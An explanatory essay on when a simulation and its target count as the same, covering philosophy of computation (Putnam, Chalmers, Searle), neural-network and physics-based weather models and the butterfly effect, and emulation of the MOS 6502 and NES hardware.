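# Whether simulated and physically realised systems share the same behaviour

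## What it means for a simulation and a physical system to be the same

A simulation is a process in one system whose states represent the states of another system, called the target, according to a model of the target. Most simulations run on digital computers. Meteorologists simulate storms, chip designers simulate circuits before a factory makes them, neuroscientists simulate nerve cells, and engineers test robots and AI programs in simulated environments before using them in real ones. People also build physical stand-ins, such as an artificial heart or an electronic circuit that fires like a nerve cell.

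Philosophers have long disputed whether a simulated system is the same as its target, mostly in the case of minds. Functionalists hold that mental states depend on causal or computational organisation and not on substrate, the physical material or hardware in which a system runs, so a brain simulated well enough might have a mind. Their critics reply that a simulated storm does not make anyone wet. Both claims can be true because "the same" covers several relations, and a simulation can stand in only some of them to its target.

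### Simulation, realisation and duplicate

A toy model of a forest fire shows how these relations differ. Brinz (2026), in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, takes it from a 1992 model by Drossel and Schwabl. The forest is a grid of squares, each with a number: 0 for empty ground, 1 for an unburned tree, 2 for a burning tree. At every time step, a 1 next to a 2 becomes a 2, a 2 becomes a 0, and all other squares stay the same. On their own, these rules are just arithmetic on a grid and could equally well describe an infectious disease. They become a model of a forest fire when we add two interpretations. One specifies the measurable properties that the numbers stand for (trees standing, alight or gone). The other specifies the causal processes that make the numbers change (burning, and heat passing from tree to tree).

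Three physical systems can follow the rules in different ways. The first is a laptop. In a simplified picture of its memory, two stores of electric charge represent each square, and their pattern of charged and uncharged changes as the rules require, but nothing in the laptop is burning. In the second, students set out candles on a large chessboard, light one in the middle, and then light and remove candles as the rules dictate. The candles have the right properties, since they are unburned, burning or gone, but the fire moves only because the students move it. In the third, the students replace the candles with matches, set close enough that each lights its neighbours, and strike one. The matches have the properties described in the model, and the fire also spreads by the process the model describes.

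Brinz defines a simulation of a target, relative to a model, as a system whose measurable properties map onto the model's mathematical states. In a duplicate, the measurable properties must also correspond one to one with the model's states and preserve their structure. Both those properties and the causal processes that change them must be the ones the model specifies. The laptop and the candles are therefore only simulations, even though the candles have flames. The matches are a duplicate because they are a second physical system with the same relevant measurable properties and causal processes as the target, within the model's margin of error.

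Brinz defines "relevant" relative to a model. An artificial heart of metal and ceramic duplicates a human heart relative to a model of fluid flow. A heart printed from human tissue duplicates it relative to an anatomical model, even though it cannot pump blood. Brinz argues that nobody has to write the model down, in reply to the objection that people can copy things without modelling them. On this view, a bored student who lays out the matches for fun has still built a duplicate of the fire. If duplication instead required sameness in every causal respect, only a perfect copy would qualify, and no two natural hearts would be duplicates of each other.

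Some structures do not depend on any particular material. An AND gate, for example, is a device whose output is 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. Engineers usually build one using voltages, but a device that does the same with magnets is also an AND gate. A physical system realises a structure when its own parts and causal processes have that structure for all relevant inputs, not only in one recorded run.

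Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, base their argument about simulated brains on a distinction between simulation and realisation. They define simulation as dependent on an observer. A climate model, for example, is about a storm because people read some of its numbers as pressure and wind speed. Realisation does not depend on an observer, because the physical states that count as one computational state must affect how the system responds when disturbed, whatever anybody calls them. A machine can therefore simulate a target and also realise a structure that the target has, so calling it "only a simulation" does not settle whether it realises that structure.

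If someone changes one square in the laptop's memory from "tree" to "burning" in the middle of a run, the neighbouring squares catch fire at the next step, which suggests that the laptop realises the fire's grid. Brinz would still deny that it does, because a grid of this kind requires neighbouring squares to act on each other directly. In an ordinary computer, the memory cells for two neighbouring squares have no more contact with each other than the cells for two distant ones. Kanai and Ma treat the status of ordinary computers as an open question, to be settled by looking at how the hardware and software are organised. Much of the disagreement in this field is about whether the relevant parts must be found on the chip or can be found only in the running program.

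"Same" is also ambiguous in a simpler way, because it can mean one and the same thing or two things of one kind. Kanai and Ma point out that two physically separate systems that realise the same organisation are two instances of it, just as two similar brains are not one person. In the first sense, then, no simulation is ever its target. But a second storm is not the first storm either, and it is just as wet, so two separate things can still be of the same kind. The disputes worth having are about whether a simulation and its target are the same in this second sense.

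### Four grades of sameness

Two systems can be the same to different degrees. At a minimum, they pass through corresponding states or give the same outputs on a single run. Input-output equivalence is much stronger, because it requires the same outputs for every possible sequence of inputs, including those nobody ever tries.

A still stronger standard requires the two systems to respond in the same way to interventions on their internal parts. An intervention changes a part of a system from outside to see what else changes. A system's causal structure is the pattern of which parts affect which others, as interventions would reveal it. Two systems can produce the same output for every input and still have quite different causal structures, because there are many ways to get from the same input to the same output.

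Two systems can also be compared by their material effects, which are whatever they do to the things around them, such as giving off heat, moisture or chemical products, or exerting force. Systems that respond alike to every intervention, whether on their inputs or their inner parts, must also agree on every input sequence and every run. But systems with the same causal structure need not have the same material effects, or vice versa. A bonfire heats the air as a forest fire does without spreading from tree to tree, and a program can reproduce a fire's pattern of spread but burn nothing around it.

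Which grade of sameness matters depends on the property. Philosophers call a property an organisational invariant if any system with the right causal structure has it, whatever the substrate. Being an AND gate is an organisational invariant, but being hot is not. Functionalists think consciousness is an organisational invariant. Kanai and Ma prove that if consciousness is grounded in causal-computational organisation, then any system that realises the organisation of a conscious brain is also conscious. They acknowledge that the proof follows almost immediately from the definitions. The conclusion depends on the premise, which defenders of biological accounts of mind reject. Defenders of integrated information theory (IIT) also reject it, because they hold that consciousness depends on the cause-effect structure of the physical substrate and not on what the system computes. Given the theorem,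 a critic who denies that such a system is conscious must name the structure or substance it lacks.

### A machine with two bits

Kanai and Ma give an example small enough to check by hand. A machine has two internal parts, x and y, each of which is 0 or 1. At every step it receives an input u, also 0 or 1. The new x is the old y. The new y is the old x XOR u, where XOR (exclusive or) gives 1 when exactly one of the two values is 1. The output is simply x:

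x(t+1) = y(t),  y(t+1) = x(t) XOR u(t),  output(t) = x(t).

Start the machine with x and y both at 0, and feed it the inputs 1, 0, 0.

| Time | x (the output) | y | Input arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | none |

The outputs are 0, 0, 1, 0. The first input goes into y, moves to x one step later, and only then appears in the output. Setting y to 0 after the first step of a repeat run erases the stored 1, so the outputs are 0, 0, 0, 0. An observer who sees only inputs and outputs cannot perform this second test.

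Four devices can produce the original outputs. The recurrent machine has two physical registers, which it reads and overwrites at every step, so the same hardware represents y throughout. The unrolled circuit has no loop. Its steps are laid out in a row, with separate components for x and y at each time step, and each component operates once. A circuit for three inputs needs eight components. The lookup table lists the right output for every possible history of inputs, which takes 15 entries for up to three inputs and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ for up to a hundred. The recording plays back the outputs 0, 0, 1, 0.

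Two further tests distinguish them. The first uses a new input sequence, 1, 1, 0, for which the correct outputs are 0, 0, 1, 1. The second uses the same sequence but holds y at 0 from time 1 onwards, as a stuck register would.

| Device | Inputs 1, 0, 0 | Inputs 1, 1, 0 | Inputs 1, 0, 0, with y set to 0 once | Inputs 1, 1, 0, with y held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent machine | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, by holding one part |
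| Unrolled circuit | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, by holding several parts |
| Lookup table | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | no such part | no such part |
| Recording | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 (wrong) | no such part | no such part |

The recording matches one run and fails as soon as the inputs change. The table is right for every input sequence it covers, but it contains no y to set. Kanai and Ma allow that a table would pass if it had a stable component that behaved as y does under every disturbance, but it would then no longer be a mere table.

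The unrolled circuit is the hard case because, within its fixed number of steps, it answers every input correctly. It also gives the right answer when y is set to 0 once, since it has a component for y at time 1. The two systems differ when y is held at 0, which takes only one change to one register in the recurrent machine. In the unrolled circuit, fixing the time-1 component alone gives 0, 0, 0, 1, and the later y components must also be fixed to get the recurrent machine's result. Kanai and Ma conclude that the two have different causal structures, since no single part of the circuit represents y over time.

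That verdict depends on what counts as one intervention. If each intervention sets a variable at a single moment (y at time 1, y at time 2), the two devices match. Causal modellers sometimes unroll a looped system this way to analyse it. If holding a component fixed over time counts as one intervention, the devices differ. This difference is physically real, because one broken register spoils every later step, while one broken component in the row spoils only its own step and whatever follows from it. Kanai and Ma leave open whether the difference matters for consciousness, and theories of consciousness disagree about it.

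### Putnam's argument that a rock computes everything

All of this assumes there is a fact about what a physical system computes. In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that there is hardly any such fact, because every ordinary object realises every finite automaton (an abstract machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for passing between them). Chalmers reconstructs and responds to this argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

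Putnam starts from the premise that a rock is never in exactly the same total state twice, because gravity and radiation from outside constantly change it. He divides the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute stages and calls the rock's states in those stages s1 to s7. He then takes an automaton, for instance one that alternates between two states, A and B. He defines a new physical state a as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7", and another, b, as "s2 or s4 or s6". The rock then goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, which matches the automaton's alternation between A and B. The same method works for any automaton of this sort and any stretch of time. If having a mind consists in realising the right automaton, then the rock has a mind.

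The trick also works on the two-bit machine. If a rock passes through four states in four minutes, we can label the first (0,0), the second and fourth (0,1), and the third (1,0). Under these labels, the rock goes through the run in the table above, including the XOR.

The rock's states amount to a recording of a single run. Had the inputs been 1, 1, 0, the rock would have passed through the same four states, and under the same labels it would have given the wrong answer. The core of Chalmers's reply is that a rule such as "A leads to B" must hold whenever the system is in A, however it got there, and so must every other rule of the automaton, including those this run never used. Putnam's labels only describe what happened between 12:00 and 12:07, so they don't guarantee this. A knock at 12:03 could have put the rock in a state that has no label.

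This is a good reply, but requiring untried transitions to hold is not enough by itself, and Chalmers spends much of the paper showing why. Suppose the rock has a clock, a part that runs reliably through a sequence of states, and a dial, a part that stays wherever one sets it. Each dial setting starts a new sequence, and with enough sequences one can label the states so that every rule of any automaton without inputs holds, whether tried or untried. Most physical objects contain something like a clock and a dial.

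Automata with inputs are harder to realise this way, because the system must branch correctly for different inputs, and Putnam did not claim that a rock could do so. He claimed that any system with the right inputs and outputs realises every automaton with those inputs and outputs, which would reduce functionalism to behaviourism, the view that only behaviour counts. His construction fails as before, because it covers only the inputs that arrived. Chalmers repairs it by adding an input memory, a part that enters a different state for every possible history of inputs. With this addition, the claim is true. For example, one machine might always output 0, while another works out whether each input is a prime number and then outputs 0 either way. With an input memory and a dial attached, the first machine satisfies the definition for realising the second. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive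 and concludes that the definition is too weak.

The remedy is to consider the structure within each state. Chalmers describes a computation as a set of components, each with its own value and its own rule of change, and requires that a distinct physical region correspond to each component. The parts must vary independently, so that one can be set without changing another, and the system must proceed correctly from every combination of values. An input memory lacks this structure. To meet the requirement trivially, every component would have to record the whole previous state of every other component. A system with three components would triple in size at each step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Such systems remain logically possible, which Chalmers admits is a flaw in the account, but none will be found in practice.

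So the answer to Putnam is to require a match for untried inputs and for interventions on separate parts. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, turn it into an equation. Let L be the physical system and H the computation. A map τ translates states of L into states of H, and a map ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. The match holds when, for every intervention i that ω covers,

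τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i)).

Intervening on the physical system and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention first and then running the computation.

The equation leaves one serious gap because it does not limit how strange the maps may be. For example, suppose the lookup table has received the input 1, and someone moves its pointer from the entry for the history "1" to the entry for the history "0". From there, the inputs 0, 0 give exactly the outputs that the two-bit machine gives after y is set to 0. An interpreter could therefore call this move "setting y to 0" and claim that the table has a y after all.

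In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any neural network can be mapped onto any algorithm so that the effects of interventions also match, provided the map can be arbitrarily complicated. They also trained maps between language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, and an algorithm for picking out the indirect object of a sentence. The match under interventions reached 100%, so the algorithm evidently came from the map. The proof does not apply to linear maps, which do little more than rotate and stretch the network's internal coordinates.

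The parts therefore have to be settled before anyone looks for a match, and people disagree about what determines them. Chalmers's requirement of separate regions is clear but too strict, since ordinary computers move data around in memory as they run. Kanai and Ma require that the states be real, causally effective divisions in the system's own dynamics, but concede that one system may have several such divisions at different scales. Geiger and colleagues accept even the strange maps as realisations in a minimal sense, but expect a map to provide a useful explanation only if it also predicts what the system does with inputs that weren't used to find the map. *The Abstraction Fallacy (2026)*, a paper from Google DeepMind, denies that any division into symbols belongs to the physics. It argues that computation exists only relative to a mapmaker with experiences, who sorts continuous physical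 quantities into a finite alphabet.

This last view is partly right, because someone does choose the voltage above which a register counts as holding a 1. But once that choice is made, the circuit determines whether grounding the register changes the output two steps later. Putnam's argument has little force where engineers can identify the parts in advance and then disturb them. It has more force for brains and trained neural networks, where most of the work is finding the parts.

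### Simulating a system and simulating its surroundings

In every example so far, a substitute replaces the system itself. A brain simulation likewise replaces the neurons with something else, and one can ask at each grade, from a matching run to material effects, how much of the original it preserves.

Tests of AI agents are different because the agent itself is not simulated. An AI agent is a program that takes actions, such as sending messages or placing orders, and reads what comes back. When a developer tests one in an invented office, only the office is simulated, and customers will later use the same program. As long as the version and settings stay the same in deployment (the use of an AI system for real work by real users), nobody needs to prove that the tested agent has the same causal structure as the deployed one.

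In *Are computer simulations experiments?*, Beisbart (2018) proposes that an experimenter intervenes on a system and observes that same system. By this criterion, running a brain simulation is not an experiment on a brain, because nobody intervenes on or observes a brain. Beisbart is writing about scientific computing in general, but the criterion also implies that testing an agent in an invented office is an experiment on the agent and a simulation only of the office. As Beisbart also notes, conditions inside an experiment often differ from those outside, so extending the result of such a test to outside conditions takes further work.

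An agent can be treated as a function f that takes the history of everything the agent has received and done and gives its next action, or the probabilities of its possible next actions. A test in simulated surroundings shows the values of f on the histories those surroundings produce. Real surroundings produce other histories. A single different reply can make the histories diverge, because the agent's next action may depend on that reply, and the reply after that depends on the action. The function f is the same in both settings, but the test provides no data about its values on histories that did not come up, even if it measured f perfectly on those that did.

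Even the two-bit machine can mislead in this way. If it starts at (0,0) in surroundings that only ever send it 0, it will always output 0, exactly as a dead wire would. If it is then moved to surroundings that send a 1, it will output 1 two steps later, with no change to its construction.

Robots fall between the two arrangements. The control program usually carries over from the simulator to the real machine, as an AI agent does, but the simulator replaces the robot's motors, joints and sensors as well as the floor it walks on.

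## Simulated storms and real weather

### The rainstorm in Searle's argument

The remark that a simulated storm leaves nobody wet goes back to the philosopher Searle (1980). His paper *Minds, brains, and programs* argues against what he calls strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things. In its main argument, the Chinese room, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with batches of Chinese symbols and English rules for matching some symbols to others. By following the rules, the person gives answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding a word. Searle concludes that running a program, whatever the program, cannot be enough for understanding.

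Near the end of "Minds, Brains, and Programs", Searle uses a simulated storm to argue that people should have been suspicious of strong AI from the start. Nobody expects a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood, or thinks that "a computer simulation of a rainstorm will leave us all drenched", so he sees no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. For Searle, a simulation needs only the right inputs and outputs and a program that turns one into the other, and mistaking it for the real thing is the same error whether it simulates pain, love or rain. Nor would anyone expect to get milk or sugar from a computer model of lactation or photosynthesis.

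Comparing a simulated mind to a simulated storm proves little on its own, because examples of things that simulations fail to produce don't show that the mind is one of them. Searle argues that it is, because brains produce understanding through their biochemistry, as glands produce milk, whereas a program as such has no causal power except to bring about its own next step. The same program could run on water pipes, or on pebbles and a roll of toilet paper. He accepts that an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain could think, and he regards whether some other chemistry has those powers as an empirical question.

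An obvious reply is that computers resemble brains in a way they don't resemble storms, because brains process information and storms do not. Searle answers with a dilemma. If "processing information" includes understanding it, saying that computers do it assumes what is in dispute. If it only means taking something in, transforming it and putting something out, stomachs and rainstorms do it too.

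### Properties that survive a change of material

Chalmers (2012) gives a better reply in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993. He concedes the point about storms and examines what makes something a storm. He calls a property an organisational invariant if it survives every change that preserves the system's causal structure, or "causal topology". Examples of such changes are moving the system, stretching it, swapping a small part for another that does the same job, and replacing a mechanical link with an electrical one.

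Most properties of a system are not preserved when only its causal topology is reproduced. An aeroplane standing on the ground has the same causal topology as it had in the air, but it isn't flying. If a surgeon gradually replaced someone's digestive organs with metal parts that interacted in the same pattern, at some point the system would stop breaking down food. No program is a hurricane, because a hurricane needs wind and air, and wetness likewise needs a liquid. Searle's examples of fire, rain, milk and sugar also depend on particular materials or physical processes, which makes them poor evidence about properties that depend on organisation alone. A simulated pocket calculator, for example, gives real sums. Reichert similarly argues in *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument* that the dryness of a simulated rainstorm is no general objection to functionalism.

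The reply does not settle which kind of property consciousness is. Chalmers thinks it is an organisational invariant, but he needs a separate argument to show this. The case is fairly easy to make for learning and belief, which are largely defined by what they do, so a system with the same causal topology has them too, apart from whatever depends on its surroundings. The case for experience is harder, and Chalmers makes it with a thought experiment called "dancing qualia".

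Chalmers argues that a silicon system with the causal topology of a brain would have the same experiences as the brain. If their experiences differed, then replacing the brain's neurons with chips, a few at a time, would have to pass through two systems that differ in less than a tenth of their parts but have different experiences, say red in one and blue in the other. Suppose the silicon circuit were installed beside the neural circuit it would replace, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch back and forth would make the person's experience jump between red and blue. But the causal topology would never change, so the person would go on thinking and talking exactly as before and could not notice the jumps. Chalmers finds this absurd and so rejects the idea that the experiences differ.

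I doubt that this will move anyone who ties experience to biochemistry, because so much rests on the word "notice".

Chalmers treats noticing as a functional change in what the system goes on to do. A critic can accept that the switch changes nothing the person does or reports and still hold that it changes what the person feels, which is strange but not contradictory. Harnad (2012), in *The causal topography of cognition*, a reply to Chalmers, holds that a computer can simulate the causal structure of cognition but not implement it, and facts about weather cannot settle this dispute.

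### Stepping the atmosphere forward

Storms also have organisational properties, which a simulation can actually share. Whether a small disturbance grows, how fast, and how far it spreads all depend on how parts of the atmosphere act on one another. A computer model of the weather can be as chaotic as the atmosphere, even though it is never wet.

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and stores the temperature, pressure, humidity and wind for each cell. The laws of fluid motion and heat give the rate at which each number is changing, given the current values in and around that cell. The program multiplies these rates by a short time step and adds the result to the old values. In its simplest form, the rule is

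x(t + Δt) = x(t) + Δt · F(x(t)),

where x is the full list of numbers, Δt is the time step and F gives the rates of change. The program then repeats the calculation from the new state. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran the German model ICON with steps of 4.5 seconds on its finest grid (2.5 km) and 144 seconds on its coarsest (80 km). That makes 19,200 or 600 steps for each simulated day. For processes too small for the grid, such models use approximate formulas called parameterisations, which estimate the average effect on each cell.

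If someone warms a patch of cells in a weather model, the air there rises, neighbouring air flows in, and the disturbance travels outwards, much as it would outdoors. So the running program responds to interventions as the atmosphere does, down to roughly the size of its cells.

Forecasts still go wrong, partly because nobody can measure the starting state exactly. Winds carry heat, moisture and momentum, and these in turn change the winds. A slightly wrong wind carries air to a slightly wrong place, where slightly wrong forces act on it, and the next error is larger. If errors grow in proportion to their size, they grow exponentially:

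error after t days = e₀ · 2^(t/T),

where e₀ is the starting error and T is the doubling time. The error reaches a tolerable maximum E after T · log₂(E/e₀) days.

If errors double every 2 days and a forecast becomes useless once its error is 32 times the starting error, the forecast lasts five doublings, or 10 days. If the starting measurement were ten times more accurate, the error would need another log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 doublings to reach the same level, which would add 6.6 days. Each further tenfold improvement would add another 6.6 days, without limit. A doubling time of 2 days is about right for errors of today's size. In Selz and Craig's runs, the variance of the winds across a set of forecasts doubled about once a day, so typical wind differences, which are proportional to the square root of the variance, doubled about every two days.

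The real atmosphere is harder to predict because very small errors grow much faster. They start where moist air rises and condenses, and can scramble the pattern of clouds within 6 to 12 hours. Waves and outflow from the cloud tops then spread them to larger scales, until even the largest weather patterns differ. Selz and Craig started the ICON model from states that differed by a thousandth of the usual measurement uncertainty. On the finest grid, the variance grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours.

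Each tenfold improvement in measurement therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first added 6.6 days and each later one added a third as much as the one before it, the total gain could never exceed about 10 days. On ICON's coarser grids, the forecast range levelled off at a total of about 12 to 13 days, however small the starting error. Meteorologists call this limit the butterfly effect, a stricter use of the term than sensitivity to starting conditions alone.

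The difference between two runs from nearly identical starts stops growing after some weeks, when they differ about as much as two unrelated days from the same season. But both have the same sunlight, mountains, seas and rotating planet, so storms of the usual sizes occur at the usual rates. A thirty-year run can give the right number of November storms and still be wrong about 12 November. Chalmers makes a similar point about chaos in the brain, that a digital simulation may not produce what the system did on a given occasion, but it produces something the system might have done if the background noise had been a little different. A second Earth with one extra butterfly would still have weather, even though that weather would also diverge from ours. A model can thus fail to match a single run, the weakest grade of sameness, merely because its starting conditions were slightly different.

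### Forecasting without the equations

Learned models instead use a neural network to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead, usually 6 to 24, from its current state. For a longer forecast, the program feeds the output back in. Engineers train the network on about 40 years of past weather, typically from ERA5, a global reconstruction that combines observations with a physics-based model. Most learned models contain no equations of motion, so any physics they have comes from the data. Once trained, learned models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics-based ones, according to *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026).

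The success of neural networks at weather forecasting came as a surprise. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) recall in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that one earlier estimate put the training data needed at 10³⁰ years. Such estimates assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a past day very like today and use what happened next as the forecast. A neural network instead fits a smooth function to the records, and can apply what it learns from one region to similar events in another.

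Computer models can forecast real hurricanes well several days ahead. On storms from 2023 and 2024, the model in Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) forecast track, strength and wind structure more than a day further ahead than other leading models could with similar accuracy. Its three-day forecasts were about as good as earlier models' two-day ones, with typical errors of around 100 km in position and 11 knots in wind speed. During the 2025 season, it helped the US National Hurricane Center forecast that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and hit Jamaica. The model was trained on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 storms. It produces a 15-day forecast in less than a minute, so in 2026 forecasters could look at 1,000 possible futures for each storm, up from 50 the year before.

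WeatherNext predicts hurricane strength accurately using grid cells 28 km across, and a smaller version with 111 km cells also does well. Forecasters had long assumed that this required a very fine grid, because a hurricane's strength depends on small-scale processes around its core. Google DeepMind says it is an open question how the model can be so accurate with such a coarse grid. Each pass through the network covers six hours, according to *WeatherNext Cyclones*, a download page for the model on Hugging Face. The model therefore takes four steps to forecast a day, while ICON takes hundreds or thousands.

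### Disturbing a learned model

Accurate forecasts of past storms don't show that a model would respond correctly to a change that never happened. Researchers test this by adding artificial disturbances. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) ran Huawei's Pangu-Weather several times from very slightly different starting states. The differences grew only slowly, with no sign of a butterfly effect.

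The same model did much better in four experiments by Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*. They started from a seasonal average, which is smoother than any state in the training data, and corrected the network's drift at every step so that the state would change only if they disturbed it. The effects of a local disturbance spread outwards at realistic speeds. Hakim and Masanam had expected immediate effects around the globe, since nothing in the training ruled this out.

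In one experiment, Hakim and Masanam gave a neural-network weather model an area of low pressure over the North Pacific without any matching wind. After an hour, air was flowing towards the low at about 5 metres per second. The wind then turned clockwise, and by the sixth hour it blew almost along the pressure contours, as expected from the Earth's rotation. In another experiment, they added low-pressure areas to the subtropical Atlantic. Those more than about 5 hectopascals below normal grew into hurricanes, while weaker ones did not. A strong one that had grown quickly in moist air died away when they set the humidity to zero, although the network has no formula for the heat that condensing water releases. Weak heating in the tropics and a disturbance on the Pacific jet stream also had realistic effects. They compared these results with theory and earlier studies, mostly qualitatively,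 and did not run a physics-based model for comparison.

Selz and Craig tested six newer models for their 2026 paper, and none reproduced the butterfly effect consistently. Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora showed no fast early growth in errors, which would imply that better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. GraphCast and some others did show it, but the errors were scattered across the map instead of concentrated where rain was falling, which suggested numerical noise. In FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, the fast growth disappeared when the same program ran on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip. After about two days, though, errors in all the models grew at about the same rate as in ICON.

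Chen and colleagues tested four models designed to generate many possible forecasts. In all four, uncertainty moved from smaller to larger scales, as it should. They also report that the models miss the rapid early growth of uncertainty at small scales, but the evidence for this is limited because three of the four started with so much small-scale spread that there was no room for growth. Their finding about energy is more informative. The three purely learned models had realistic amounts of energy at most scales but did not reproduce the atmosphere's net transfer of energy from smaller motions to larger ones. Both 2026 studies started all their main forecasts from one date, 26 June 2021, so other weather might give somewhat different results.

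*Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) used the learned model FuXi to find the disturbances that would grow most and make a cyclone forecast least accurate. In the atmosphere around the cyclone, these disturbances developed in much the same way in FuXi and the physics-based model WRF.

The size of the disturbance probably explains most of the conflict. Learned models tend to respond realistically to disturbances big enough to show on a weather map, and unrealistically to tiny ones. They seem to capture much of the atmosphere's large-scale causal structure but not the fast, small-scale part.

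Hassanzadeh and colleagues found further evidence of this by training networks to predict yesterday's weather from today's. By a standard measure of skill, forecasts stayed useful for 9.1 days and these "backcasts" for 6.5. Physics-based equations fail when run backwards because friction and mixing smooth differences away. A ripple that shrinks tenfold every hour going forwards grows tenfold every hour going backwards, so an error of one part in a million reaches full size in six hours. A network that can predict the past for 6.5 days therefore can't have all of the atmosphere's dynamics.

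They trace the problem to training data that leave out small, fast motions. They tested this on Lorenz 96, a toy system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on widely spaced snapshots of the slow variables forecast well, but they could also predict the past and showed no butterfly effect. Networks of the same design trained on every variable at every time step behaved much more like the true system, in that small errors grew rapidly and backward runs became unstable, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

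Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. It has separate networks for steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Used alone, the 24-hour network gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The 1-hour network showed error growth resembling the butterfly effect, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. This comparison is imperfect because the 1-hour network must run 24 times as often, which gives its own mistakes more chances to accumulate. Lorenz 96 gives cleaner evidence. Even at the shortest time step, rapid error growth was mostly absent unless the networks included the fast variables.

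Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that learned models are accurate partly because they lack the small motions in which errors would multiply. A network can learn the average effect of these motions on larger ones without containing them. Selz and Craig instead blame errors in the reconstructed weather used for training. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same failure appears in Lorenz 96, where the training data contain no measurement errors.

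The missing structure hardly matters for next week's forecast. Selz and Craig estimate that butterfly-like error growth takes over only when the starting uncertainty falls to about a tenth of today's. The missing structure may matter more for storms beyond anything on record, which learned models have forecast poorly, though nobody has shown that the missing small scales are the reason. Climate projection is an even harder test. In idealised experiments that Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite, learned models with missing variables got the response to outside influences wrong. A large rise in carbon dioxide is one such influence, and the past 40 years of weather include only the start of it.

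## One computer imitated by another

Weather models fall short partly because nobody can measure the atmosphere exactly or track its smallest motions. An old computer chip is much easier to simulate. Its job was to compute, and it did so with a limited number of 0s and 1s, all of which a simulation can store. If any simulation can be the same as its target, a simulation of a chip should be. A program that reproduces another machine's behaviour is called an emulator. People who finish a 1980s game on an emulator have really finished it, even though the console it was written for may no longer exist.

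### From instructions down to transistors

The MOS 6502 is a good test case because engineers know every transistor in it. This processor, or a close variant, ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari games console of the late 1970s. To a programmer, it is a handful of registers attached to a memory. A program is a list of instructions, such as "add 1 to the number at this address", and each instruction takes several ticks of the chip's clock.

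An instruction-level emulator reads each instruction and changes its own copy of the registers and memory as the real chip would. The copy matches the chip at the end of every instruction, but not necessarily in between. A cycle-level emulator also reproduces what passes between the processor and the rest of the machine at every clock tick, including each address, read and write. A transistor-level simulation works out whether each wire inside the chip is at a high or low voltage and each transistor is on or off. Nobody has to program the instructions into it, because they follow from the wiring.

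James, Silverman and Silverman describe in *Visualizing a classic CPU in action* how they built a transistor-level simulation of the 6502. They traced every physical layer of the chip as a set of polygons and converted the tracing into a network of wires and transistors. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used the resulting map of 3,510 transistors to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They then removed transistors one at a time to see which games would still start. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, removing any one of 1,565 others made no difference, and removing some of the rest affected only one game.

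Jonas and Kording wanted to warn neuroscientists that finding a "Donkey Kong transistor" explains very little about how a processor works. Their experiment also shows that a transistor-level simulation can reveal what a broken transistor would do, at least within the running program. This is not possible in an instruction-level emulator, which has no transistors to remove. The experiment does not settle whether the laptop's own hardware has the same causal structure.

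### A game that needs the console to ignore a write

The processor in the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES) is a relative of the 6502. Its INC instruction adds 1 to a number in memory. Green and Yliluoma's *NES Double-Write Behavior Tests* list the six clock cycles of the instruction's usual form. The processor reads the instruction and the address in the first three cycles and the old number in the fourth. It writes the old number back unchanged in the fifth and writes the new one in the sixth. An instruction-level emulator can leave out the fifth cycle, since the memory ends up holding the new number either way.

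The extra write matters when the address belongs to something other than ordinary memory. Many NES cartridges contain a chip called the MMC1, which selects the part of the game that the processor can read. According to NESdev Wiki's *MMC1*, a program sets this chip by sending it five bits, one write at a time, and resets it by writing any number from 128 to 255. Bill & Ted's Excellent Adventure resets it by using INC on a location that contains 255. The processor first writes back 255, which resets the chip. One cycle later it writes 0, because adding 1 to 255, the largest number that fits in eight bits, wraps around to 0. This second write has no effect because the MMC1 ignores a data bit that arrives on the cycle straight after another write.

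An emulator that performs only the final write never resets the chip. If it performs both writes but doesn't keep track of cycles, it resets the chip and then counts the 0 as the first of the next five bits, so the next setting comes out wrong. Ignoring the second write every time also fails, because another game, Shinsenden, puts its reset in the second write and crashes without it.

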